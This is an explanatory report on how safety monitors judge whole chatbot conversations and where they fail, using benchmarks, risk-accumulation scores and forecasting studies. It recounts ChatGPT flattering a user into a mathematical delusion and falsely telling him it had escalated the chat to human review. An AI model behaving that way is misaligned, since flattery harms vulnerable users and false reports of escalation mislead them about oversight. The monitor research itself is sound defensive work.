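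In the trial, one flagged message was enough to mark a whole conversation, which made false alarms more likely in long conversations. Phang and colleagues tested a correction that calculates the chance of finding at least one flag in a random sample of *K* messages. For a conversation of *N* messages with *m* flags, the adjusted score is 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *K* set to 10, two flags give a score of 1 in a 10-message conversation and 0.19 in a 100-message conversation. After the correction, heavy users still triggered the classifiers more than light users, but by a smaller margin.

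### What the classifiers found in Allan Brooks's chats

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in May 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini chatbot.

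Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that when he ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the conversation, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

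Neither label belongs to the original 25 classifiers. Both labels may come from a later set of 53, which Phang and colleagues built after seeing their early results and published with the first set.

Telling a man that he is a mathematical genius triggers no word list and falls under none of ShieldGemma's four guidelines. But once somebody had defined agreement and flattery as categories, a classifier flagged them in message after message. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety system. OpenAI had described its work with MIT as a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers in practice.

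When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, the chatbot claimed to have marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident", so he had reason to think that somebody was monitoring it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. The company told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

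### How often do the same labels fire on harmless chats?

Like the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, Brooks's chats have no comparison group. "Unwavering agreement" would be 17 times as common in his chats if it appeared in 5% of messages in harmless chats, but only 1.2 times as common if it appeared in 70%. At 70%, a flag would barely help to tell harmful chats from harmless ones. That figure is conceivable, because people often ask chatbots to confirm true things or help with sensible plans, and a good reply usually agrees.

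Narrower labels seem to fire less often. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and found that most classifiers rarely fired for most users. A small number of users triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. The study doesn't establish whether those users were harmed, so it can't provide a false positive rate. But it shows that an operator can define some kinds of emotional behaviour narrowly enough that they are unusual even among heavy users.

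Standard toxicity classifiers also flag few messages. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbot services. Detoxify, a freely available classifier, flagged 1.6% of the chatbots' turns, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2%. The share of turns flagged in error can be no higher than these figures.

The two tools often disagreed about where the toxicity was. Detoxify found the highest rate in Claude's replies (6.4%), while OpenAI's tool found 3.1% for Claude and the highest rate for Grok (6.3%). The sample of Claude conversations was small, and people may avoid sharing their most troubling chats. Neither tool is designed to detect flattery, so low toxicity rates are not evidence that flattery was rare.

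A classifier can therefore judge how a message is written once someone has defined what to look for. Pet names and claims of sentience are easier to define than agreement and praise, which are also part of ordinary helpfulness. A fair test would apply the labels from Brooks's chats to the chats of people who used the same chatbot as heavily and came to no harm, and have human readers check a random sample of the flags.

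## What does reading the whole conversation add?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I've found a home for the dog. It's a relief to know everyone will manage without me." Ten messages later, the same user asks, "Can you help me write a nice letter to my sister?" A classifier that reads each message separately should pass this request, because nothing in it suggests harm. A careful reader of the whole conversation would see that the letter may be a goodbye, and would ask how the user is feeling before helping to write it.

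Earlier messages can also make a request look safer. If the conversation began with "I'm moving to New Zealand on Friday", the dog and the letter are probably part of the move. Context can therefore help a detector catch more harm and raise fewer false alarms, if it receives the relevant message and uses it.

The best current models can usually recognize when something said a few turns earlier makes a request risky. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 195 everyday conversations with this kind of risk, many of which included photographs. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to make a cold tomato dish on the same board, without having said that it is clean. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, handled the risk properly in 93% of conversations, and the weakest did so in 3%. However, the conversations had only three or four user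 turns, and the models were replying to the user, which is a different task from judging someone else's conversation.

### Transcript, window or summary

An operator can give a judge the full transcript, a sliding window of the most recent messages, or a summary that another model keeps up to date. The table compares these options for a 300-message conversation in which the judge runs after every message.

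| What the judge reads each time | Total messages read | Does it include the remark about the dog? |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 45,150 | Yes |
| Last 50 messages | 13,775 | Only until 49 more messages have arrived |
| New message, plus a summary as long as five messages | 1,800 | Only if the summary mentions it |

If the judge processes the full transcript after every new message, the total number of messages it processes, counting repeats, grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. For the longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs, which had 5,067 messages, the total would be about 12.8 million. Running the judge after every tenth message would cut that to about a tenth, but could delay an alarm by nine messages.

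Reading only a window of recent messages costs less and works reasonably well for repeated patterns. Fifty messages would be enough to show that a chatbot agrees with every suspicion a man has about his sister, but not that he trusted her three hundred messages ago. The window would also leave out a single important remark made earlier, such as the one about the dog.

Summaries can carry information from one conversation to another, but the model that writes them has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. The user's first mention of the dog is ambiguous, so a summary could easily omit it. Cumulative reinforcement is even easier to omit, because no single reply is worth noting. The summary would have to describe a pattern across replies, such as the chatbot not having disagreed once.

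An operator can also keep only a warning from earlier messages instead of the whole conversation. Ash, a mental health chatbot described in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), uses a separate classifier to check users' messages for suicide risk. A confirmed risk puts Ash under closer monitoring for up to five turns, or until the session ends. This takes little computation, but it works only after a message is alarming enough to trigger the classifier.

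Another way to save money is to compress the transcript. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained guard models on conversations condensed into a single message, for example as a hyphenated list. The best version caught 93.8% of attempts to manipulate a chatbot into breaking its rules, while the average input shrank from 3,231 tokens to 173. Compressing that much must discard most of the text, which may be acceptable when the evidence is in a few of the user's requests, but flattery is spread across the chatbot's replies.

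### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI uses the summary method for notes it keeps between conversations, called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT doesn't use them as a general memory of the user. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

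OpenAI announced the summaries in May 2026, together with new training to help ChatGPT recognise warning signs that build up within one conversation. It tested ChatGPT internally on conversations that imitated high-risk situations and measured how often it gave the intended safe response. The table shows the improvements OpenAI reported.

| Where the warning signs were | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
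|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the same long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| In a separate conversation (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These numbers are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30%, leaving most replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving few unsafe. The company also chose difficult cases, so the results don't measure how often ChatGPT responds safely in general.

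In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone, and a high average can still include a few serious mistakes.

The announcement gives no false positive rate, so it is unclear how often the system writes a summary about someone who is not at risk. OpenAI did find that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries rarely make ordinary chats worse, but it is weaker evidence about borderline cases, such as a novelist writing about suicide.

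The work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Someone like Allan Brooks could talk about a mathematical discovery for weeks without triggering a summary from the system.

### Early tests, in which context barely helped

Some early tests of whether context helps moderation had disappointing results. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups. One group read each comment alone, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. A comment like "Great argument!" could be praise or sarcasm, depending on what came before.

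The two groups disagreed on only 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine seemed more toxic in context and four less. Pavlopoulos and colleagues then trained a range of classifiers on a larger set of 20,000 comments and found no evidence that including the previous comment improved them.

The small number of affected comments probably explains much of this. If context changes the right answer for 5% of comments, even a classifier that uses it perfectly gains only about five percentage points, and it has few examples to learn from. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), collected 10,000 posts labelled both with and without the previous post so that models could learn to identify the rare posts where context matters.

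Context had a larger effect on the tweets reanalysed in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021). The same group had labelled the tweets twice, three months apart, first alone and then with up to five earlier tweets. The label changed for 12% of them, and 81% of those changes were from toxic to harmless. Many of the tweets used swear words for emphasis in a conversation about something like food or family.

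One of the researchers examined all 1,070 changed labels and judged that context had been necessary in 55% of cases, or about 7% of all the tweets. In another 10% of the changed labels, the new label was wrong, possibly because the tone of the surrounding tweets had misled people.

### Later tests, in which it helped more

More recent studies have found larger effects, partly because they use material in which context matters. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) reports that one classifier's recall on abuse aimed at people's identity was 60.1% overall but 25.3% when the abuse depended on earlier messages. This shows that detectors miss such abuse, but it doesn't show that giving them the earlier messages would fix the problem.

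*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, with and without the user's earlier messages. Including those messages raised accuracy from 77% to 89% and cut the false positive rate from 51% to 22%.

The history mainly reduced false alarms there, since recall was already 94% without it and rose only to 96%. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that recognises when a user is a child. Without contextual support, recall rose from 90% to 92%, but precision fell from 94% to 87% because the system mistook more adults for children. The researchers removed other kinds of support at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context.

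A blocklist can't benefit in this way, because a longer text only gives it more opportunities for a match.

### What Roblox's moderation missed

Roblox is an online gaming platform with many users under 18. Its automated moderation replaces unsuitable text with hash signs before other players can read it. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded the chat window in four popular games to find out what still gets through. They used text recognition software to extract about two million messages from 105,214 users.

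They divided the messages into conversations of 50 lines, reasoning that both people and models need the surrounding exchange to tell harmless messages from grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse the child. Two annotators labelled 2,000 of these conversations and settled disagreements by discussion. After 33 conversations that were not in English were set aside, 287 were unsafe and 1,680 safe.

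The researchers tested four language models against these labels. The one they chose, gpt-oss-120b, caught 71.4% of the unsafe conversations (recall), and 31.9% of its flags were correct (precision), which implies a false positive rate of about 26%.

Those figures count a conversation as flagged unless the model called it "absolutely safe". For the full collection, the researchers considered only conversations the model called "absolutely unsafe". Of the 440 verdicts they checked by hand, 322 (73%) were correct. The stricter threshold made the flags more reliable, but presumably missed more unsafe conversations.

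The unsafe conversations included grooming, bullying, threats, sexual content and attempts to obtain personal information. In one, a player said they wanted to see another player, and the conversation turned to addresses and then to wanting to meet that day. In others, someone asked which other apps a player used. This is an ordinary question between friends, but it can also be a way to move a child somewhere with less moderation.

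Users also split forbidden requests across several lines. After Roblox masked one message, a player who wanted someone's phone number typed "numbe" and then "r". A filter can reassemble the word only if it reads several consecutive lines together.

But much of what got through didn't depend on context. Some of it was plain abuse with altered spelling, which a better word filter might have caught. The researchers never ran their model on single messages, so the study doesn't measure how much the 50-line conversations helped. Because they started from messages that remained visible, they can't say what share of harmful messages Roblox blocks.

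Kaushik and Hasan recommend that Roblox judge a window of messages instead of each message separately. They acknowledge that doing this for every user could require an unsustainable amount of computing, so they suggest reserving the slower, more thorough checks for users whose messages the existing filter has repeatedly masked. This would suit Roblox, where a small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages, but it would be less useful for finding people who never trigger the filter.

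### Can judges recognise manipulation when they have the context?

In AI companion chats, harm often appears later in the conversation. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions to simulated users who were trying to provoke a particular kind of harmful behaviour. On average, 10% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, compared with 28% of seven-turn ones. In 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the companion's first reply was safe. A test of first replies would have missed these failures, although some of the later replies may have been recognisably harmful on their own.

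Liao and colleagues then tested whether guard models could identify the harm when given the dialogue so far and a written list of 13 harm categories. For manipulation, three existing guards each had an F1 score of 0, meaning they never correctly identified it. Three general-purpose models scored between 0.30 and 0.36, and a guard the researchers had trained on examples from their own simulations scored 0.46. Context and a definition were not enough for the existing guards, and specific training helped, but the resulting score was still modest.

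On the simpler question of whether a reply was safe or unsafe, the specially trained guard had an F1 score of 0.77. A guard that flagged everything would have scored 0.76, because 62% of the test examples were unsafe. The difference is clearer in accuracy, which was 74% for the trained guard and would have been 62% for flagging everything.

Real companion chats are similarly hard to judge. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma collected conversations with the chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit, and had 20 language models judge 2,123 of them. The best models were right about 85% of the time, but false positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% of the harmless conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%. No model had a precision above 75% for manipulation.

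The false positive rates are probably higher than they would be on typical chats, because the researchers kept a conversation, harmless or not, only if at least four of six screening models had already flagged it. Many of the conversations were also short screenshots, with an average length of seven messages, so the judges may have lacked earlier context that the users had.

Judges seem to do better when the harm is more specific. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a system from the health company Sword Health that screens for risk of self-harm or violence. Its classifier processes each new message together with all the previous turns, and a second model checks anything the classifier flags. On 400 simulated conversations labelled by psychologists, recall was 92% and the false positive rate was 15%.

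The system was much better at identifying risky conversations than risky turns, for which its recall was only 57%. The system first raised a flag at the same turn as the psychologists in 55% of the unsafe conversations and at least one turn later in 35%. The psychologists disagreed about when the risk began, so some of this delay reflects how hard that point is to identify.

Areias and colleagues' results also depended on how they labeled conversations. They counted a conversation as risky if any psychologist did. When they used a majority vote instead, precision for violence against others fell from 84% to 55%.

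Simulated conversations may also be easier to judge than real ones. In a test of full-transcript detectors, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of almost 1.0 on synthetic conversations but 0.695 on human-written ones.

### How earlier turns can distort a verdict

A judge can miss evidence in a long transcript. Language models tend to make less use of information in the middle of a long text than at the beginning or end, which is one reason Kaushik and Hasan kept their conversations to 50 lines. Areias and colleagues found no decline in longer conversations, but only 47 of their 400 had 19 or more turns, so their result doesn't show how the system would perform on a conversation of a thousand turns.

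Earlier turns can also influence a judge too much. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated conversations between chatbots and users in worsening psychological crises. A language model judged whether each reply made the situation better, worse or neither. The researchers withheld the conversation history from the judge because it might mark down a reasonable tenth reply after reading nine bad ones.

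The researchers instead gave the judge a description of the scenario, which had a similar weakness because it included the harmful outcome they expected. That information may lead the judge to fault replies it would otherwise accept. The researchers didn't compare verdicts with and without the history, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Deng and colleagues instead gave their judge the whole conversation and told it to assess each reply only on the evidence available at that point. This preserves the context and should limit hindsight if the judge follows the instruction.

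Context might also make a judge too lenient. In Luthra's experiments, models affirmed delusional claims during a conversation even though they had criticised the same claims in isolation. A separate judge may be less susceptible because it isn't taking part in the conversation, but a long, friendly transcript could still make an unhealthy reply seem normal.

Whether this influence is a fault depends on the operator's purpose. Earlier turns should affect the judgement if the operator is deciding whether somebody should check on a user. But if the operator is deciding which reply to block, or counting harmful replies, a judge that is more likely to flag a reply because earlier turns looked suspicious will give misleading results. Moore and colleagues' annotator was a compromise, as it labelled one message at a time but also read the three before it.

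### Keeping and reading private conversations

A message-level filter can discard each message after checking it, but a judge that uses context needs the operator to store earlier messages, or notes about them, and to let software read them together. The conversations where this would help most include people's accounts of their loneliness, relationships and thoughts of suicide.

Companies already keep some conversations that users might expect to disappear. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in a user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

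Once a company stores conversations, others may be able to demand them. During a lawsuit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to retain ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI opposed the order and said only a small legal and security team could access the data, but users had no control over whether their deleted chats were kept.

Automated checks can reduce the number of people who read private conversations. OpenAI has developed Private Safety Processing for this purpose, but according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, it is available only to eligible business customers and developers. It doesn't cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT, where most intimate conversations presumably take place.

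Measuring a judge's errors also intrudes on privacy, because people have to read some of the conversations to check its flags. The Roblox researchers collected children's messages without asking for consent, which they considered impractical to obtain. A university ethics board approved the study after a full review. The researchers removed usernames, ran the language models on their own computers and did not release the messages. In their study of ordinary ChatGPT use, Phang and colleagues had no one read the conversations, so they could not check the classifiers' flags.

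Summaries could let an operator delete transcripts sooner. But a note that a user may be suicidal is itself highly sensitive, and once the transcript is gone, neither the user nor the operator can check whether the note is true.

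## What does tracking change from turn to turn add?

A trajectory-level monitor doesn't have to reread the whole conversation, because it carries a running score from one turn to the next.

### A running risk score

The simplest running score adds up the scores of individual turns while letting old ones fade. If sₜ is the risk score of turn *t*, the running score is

Rₜ = λRₜ₋₁ + sₜ, starting from R₀ = 0.

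The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old total kept at each turn. With λ = 0.8, a turn's contribution shrinks to 64% after two more turns and to 11% after ten.

Suppose a message-level filter blocks any reply that scores 0.5 or more, and a separate alarm sounds when the running score reaches 1.2.

| Turn | Score of this reply | Carried over (0.8 × previous total) | Running score |
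|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.32 |

The message-level filter passes all six replies, but the alarm goes off at turn six. If the same scores came in reverse order, the running score would peak at 1.16 and the alarm would not go off, because the higher scores would have faded by the end.

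Fading also keeps a conversation from setting off the alarm just because it is long. If every turn scores *s*, the total levels off at *s* ÷ (1 − λ), here 5*s*. The total for a chatbot that always scores 0.2 never exceeds 1.0, while the total for one that always scores 0.3 crosses the 1.2 threshold on the eighth turn. Multiplying the total by 1 − λ turns it into a moving average, like the one AERIC uses within a single reply. An average can't exceed its highest input, so its threshold, here 0.24, must be lower than the message-level filter's.

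A related method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, dates from 1954. *SafeDream* (2026) uses it to detect users who try to talk a model into breaking its rules. It keeps a running total, Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), where Λₜ is the turn's risk score converted to log-odds and κ is the average for harmless conversations. The total stays near zero in a harmless conversation and climbs over a run of slightly risky turns. Statisticians have proved that CUSUM detects a change as fast as possible for a given false alarm rate. But the proof assumes independent observations whose behaviour before and after the change is known, and conversations don't meet those conditions.

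Adding up scores helps when errors are random, because they tend to cancel out, but not when a classifier makes the same mistake every time. If it rates a warm but harmless chatbot slightly too high on every turn, those errors accumulate just as real evidence would.

### The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* uses the name Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA) for harm that builds up across turns that each look acceptable. Its monitor tracks three signals.

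Topic drift measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening purpose. A language model converts that purpose and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Drift is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so it ranges from 0 (no change) to 2.

The disclosure signal tracks what the chatbot has revealed about each person or organisation. Each fact has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The monitor adds the weights of the revealed facts, multiplies the sum by the square of the share of the profile revealed, and divides by the maximum possible weight. The share is squared on the idea that a nearly complete profile is much more dangerous than a few scattered facts. For a profile of four facts weighted 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, revealing the two least sensitive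 gives a signal of 0.15 × 0.5² ÷ 0.70, or about 0.05. Revealing the third raises it to about 0.28, and revealing the fourth raises it to 1.

Growing compliance means that the chatbot refuses or hedges less often. To measure this, the monitor labels each reply and fits a straight line to the labels from recent turns. The released version uses a list of keywords and phrases to recognise refusals.

The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum. After rescaling, drift counts for 35%, disclosures for 45% and compliance for 20%, and a conversation's overall score is its highest score at any turn. The alternative is CRA-Net, a small neural network trained on labelled conversations. At each turn it takes in the three signals and a few other figures, such as the length of the reply. It also keeps a memory of earlier turns, so it can learn that a small rise in one signal matters more when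 another is rising too.

### How well the framework did

The framework's benchmark has 1,200 artificial conversations, each with eight user turns. In half of them, the user pursues a prohibited request over several turns, gradually pushes the model to comply, or collects private information. The other half are harmless counterparts on matching topics.

The table gives results for 240 test conversations. The false positive rates apply at a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations. For the reworded version, a language model paraphrased the benchmark's stock sentences, and the researchers retrained and retested the detectors. The last column is for human-written conversations, which none of the detectors had trained on.

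| Detector | AUROC, original | False positive rate, original | AUROC, reworded | False positive rate, reworded | AUROC, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic drift alone | 0.553 | 67% | 0.616 | 71% | 0.616 |
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 67% | 0.569 | 73% | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 43% | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, trained to disregard the type of attack | 0.919 | 29% | 0.919 | 18% | 0.929 |
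| GPT-4o-mini judge, full transcript | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 3, full transcript | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard, full transcript | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.997 |

The weighted sum did badly mainly on the collection of private information. Many of the harmless twins were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, whose life stories contain more names and places than those of the fictional targets, so the disclosure signal was higher for the harmless conversations. On the other two types of harm, the weighted sum had an AUROC of at least 0.985.

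CRA-Net's near-perfect result depended partly on the benchmark's stock sentences, since its false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 43% when the wording was more varied. It also had trouble with some types of harm it hadn't been trained on. Trained on two types and tested on the third, it had an AUROC of 1.000 for pressure to comply, 0.447 for divided requests, and 0.000 (a completely reversed ranking) for collecting private information.

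The human-written test used 750 harmful conversations and 222 harmless ones, all with three user turns. CRA-Net usually ranked the harmful ones above the harmless ones, but at the threshold set on artificial conversations, it caught only 21% of the harmful ones and flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so a detector could have told some of them apart by their source.

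In each test, a model that read the full transcript did best, so the case for tracking is that it might be faster or cheaper. The paper rules out the GPT-4o-mini judge for everyday use because of its cost, its delay of one to three seconds and the need to send conversations to another company. But the paper's estimate of $0.0003 per conversation comes to $300 for a million conversations, if the judge reads each one once.

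The released monitor isn't clearly faster than a guard model either. Computing its signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in eight-turn conversations and 1.7 seconds per turn in 128-turn ones, because the code reprocesses the whole conversation so far at every turn. Llama Guard took 84 milliseconds to process an entire eight-turn transcript.

### When length gives the answer away

CoSafe, an earlier collection of 1,800 conversations, shows how easily a test of trajectory monitors can go wrong. The 750 conversations in which harm builds up gradually all have three user turns, and the 1,050 in the comparison group all have one. A monitor that only counts user turns would therefore score an AUROC of 1.000.

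On CoSafe, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.9999. The AUROC fell to 0.083 when the same 750 conversations were compared with 132 harmless ones that also had three turns. Harmless chats often move between unrelated subjects, which raises topic drift. With the threshold from CoSafe, the weighted sum flagged all 120 ordinary conversations it was tested on.

CoSafe's comparison group isn't harmless either, because it contains many direct requests for harmful material. This probably explains why the GPT-4o-mini judge, which was perfect on the other benchmark, had an AUROC of only 0.659 on CoSafe.

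The same problem could affect research on delusions and dependence. A detector trained to tell Moore and colleagues' logs from typical chats could do very well just by labeling long conversations as harmful.

### Harm that never changes the subject

The CRA benchmark tests whether a monitor can recognise a user trying to get something harmful from a chatbot. The man who comes to suspect his sister isn't trying to do that. His conversation stays on his family, so topic drift may remain low. The chatbot reveals no private information, and it can't become more compliant because it never refused anything. All three signals could stay nearly flat for three hundred messages.

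The benchmark's extended version includes a type of harmful conversation that keeps to a consistent theme. The weighted sum's AUROC on that type was 0.268, which is some evidence of this weakness.

Akpinar and colleagues point out that most work on monitoring longer conversations assumes an adversary, a clear definition of success and an identifiable point of failure, but psychological harm may involve none of these.

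### Forecasting when a discussion turns hostile

Research on arguments between people is closer to the problem of tone, because a discussion can become tense well before anyone breaks a rule. In the Conversations Gone Awry task, a system reads an online discussion one comment at a time and tries to raise an alert before someone makes a personal attack. *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019), by Jonathan Chang and Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, introduced CRAFT, an early system for this task.

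*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared CRAFT with 12 newer models on 19,578 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum for debate. Half the discussions ended in a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. One alert at any point counts as a prediction that the discussion will end that way. The paper also measured the horizon, the average number of comments between a correct alert and the removed comment.

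CRAFT gave the longest warning but wrongly flagged more than half of the civil discussions. Gemma2 9B, a small open model from Google, was the most accurate. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, then tried to reduce its false alarms.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 comments |
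| Gemma2 9B | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% | 3.9 comments |
| Gemma2 9B, waiting if tension seems likely to fall | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% | 3.8 comments |
| Gemma2 9B, with a higher threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% | 3.7 comments |

The method came from watching people do the task. Nine volunteers read discussions comment by comment and decided when to raise an alert. In their second round, they wrongly flagged 15.6% of civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for Gemma2 on the same sample, though they caught only 55.6% of the hostile ones. They raised alerts at a lower average level of tension than the model did, as measured by the model's own score, so they weren't simply waiting for more tension. They seemed better at recognising when an argument was about to cool down, since tension fell immediately after only 24% of their alerts, compared with 61% of the model's.

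To imitate this, the system generates ten possible next comments whenever it would normally raise an alert. If at least eight of them would calm the discussion enough to bring the score below the threshold, it waits for the real next comment. This reduced the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7%, but most of that improvement was a trade-off against recall. Raising the threshold instead gave the same false positive rate, with recall only 1.6 percentage points lower.

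Forecasting models also have trouble detecting that a discussion has recovered. Tran and colleagues counted how often a model first predicted an attack and then withdrew that prediction by the end. Gemma2 did so correctly in 8.4% of discussions and wrongly in 6.6%, so a system that cancels its own warnings may do so when an attack is still coming.

These results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The task is also easier to label than flattery is, because a moderator's decision marks the moment when the discussion failed. A conversation in which a chatbot encourages a delusion may never have such a moment.

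### How to penalise a late alarm

Recall is the same whether a system raises an alert on the third message or the three-hundredth. The eRisk competition, which tests early detection of mental health problems from social media, uses measures that account for delay. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's depression task, in which systems followed 102 people with depression and 807 others on Reddit. The systems received one discussion thread at a time and could either wait for more or raise an alert, which they could not withdraw.

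The competition's original measure is Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE), for which lower is better. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the penalties as 1 for a missed case, 0.129 for a false alarm and 0 for correctly raising no alert. A correct alert after *k* posts has a penalty of 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + eᵏ⁻ᵒ), where *o* is a deadline, often 50 posts.

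That formula barely penalises delay before the deadline, but after it a correct alert scores almost as badly as a miss. A newer measure increases the penalty more gradually, using −1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.0078(k − 1))).

| Posts read before a correct alert | ERDE cost, deadline of 50 | Newer penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Almost 0 | 0.03 |
| 40 | Almost 0 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
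| 60 | Almost 1 | 0.23 |
| 142 | 1 | 0.50 |

The organisers calculate the final score by multiplying F1 by 1 minus the median penalty. The best system in 2025 had an F1 of 0.85 and a median delay of eight posts, so its final score was 0.82. Its precision was 77% and its recall 94%, which imply a false positive rate of about 3.5%.

ERDE can give a useless system a respectable score. Several entries in 2025 caught every depressed user with a precision of 11%, which is what a system would get by flagging everybody. They scored 0.10 on ERDE, where lower is better. An entry that caught only 1% of depressed users scored 0.11, and the best entries scored 0.03. The newer measure separates the two kinds of failure much more clearly, with 0.20 for the entries that flagged nearly everyone and 0.02 for the one that missed nearly everyone.

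The right penalty also depends on how quickly harm develops. In eRisk's 2026 conversational task, where systems question simulated people, the penalty reaches 0.5 at 30 messages, according to *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026).

It is sometimes unclear when to start measuring a detector's delay. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a dataset in which even the users labelled negative were already at some risk. Detectors had to recognise when a user crossed a more serious threshold, and most did poorly on measures of early detection. Heavy users of companion chatbots may present a similar problem.

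*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes a system trained to choose the best moment for an alert. The system updates a probability of depression after each thread. A small neural network then takes as input the current probability, its latest change, its highest value so far, the number of threads and the amount of text. The system raises an alert only after three confident rounds in a row, so one sad post isn't enough. On the 2026 test, the main version had a precision of 80%, a recall of 65% and a median delay of eight rounds.

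Requiring three confident rounds instead of one reduced false alarms only from 17 to 16 in a validation set of 179 people. Nine people without depression scored above 0.90 throughout. They wrote empathetically about depression, so waiting for more of their posts only gave the system more of the same evidence.

### Tracking the chatbot's own tone

A monitor can also mistake a chatbot's empathy for harm. Park and colleagues built a monitor called GAUGE, which tracks how likely a model is to use words from an emotion lexicon as it writes a reply. It had an AUROC of 0.67 on DiaSafety, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3. But a supportive sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" might get a high score. GAUGE scores each reply separately, and adding up those scores over a conversation could make a consistently supportive chatbot look increasingly dangerous.

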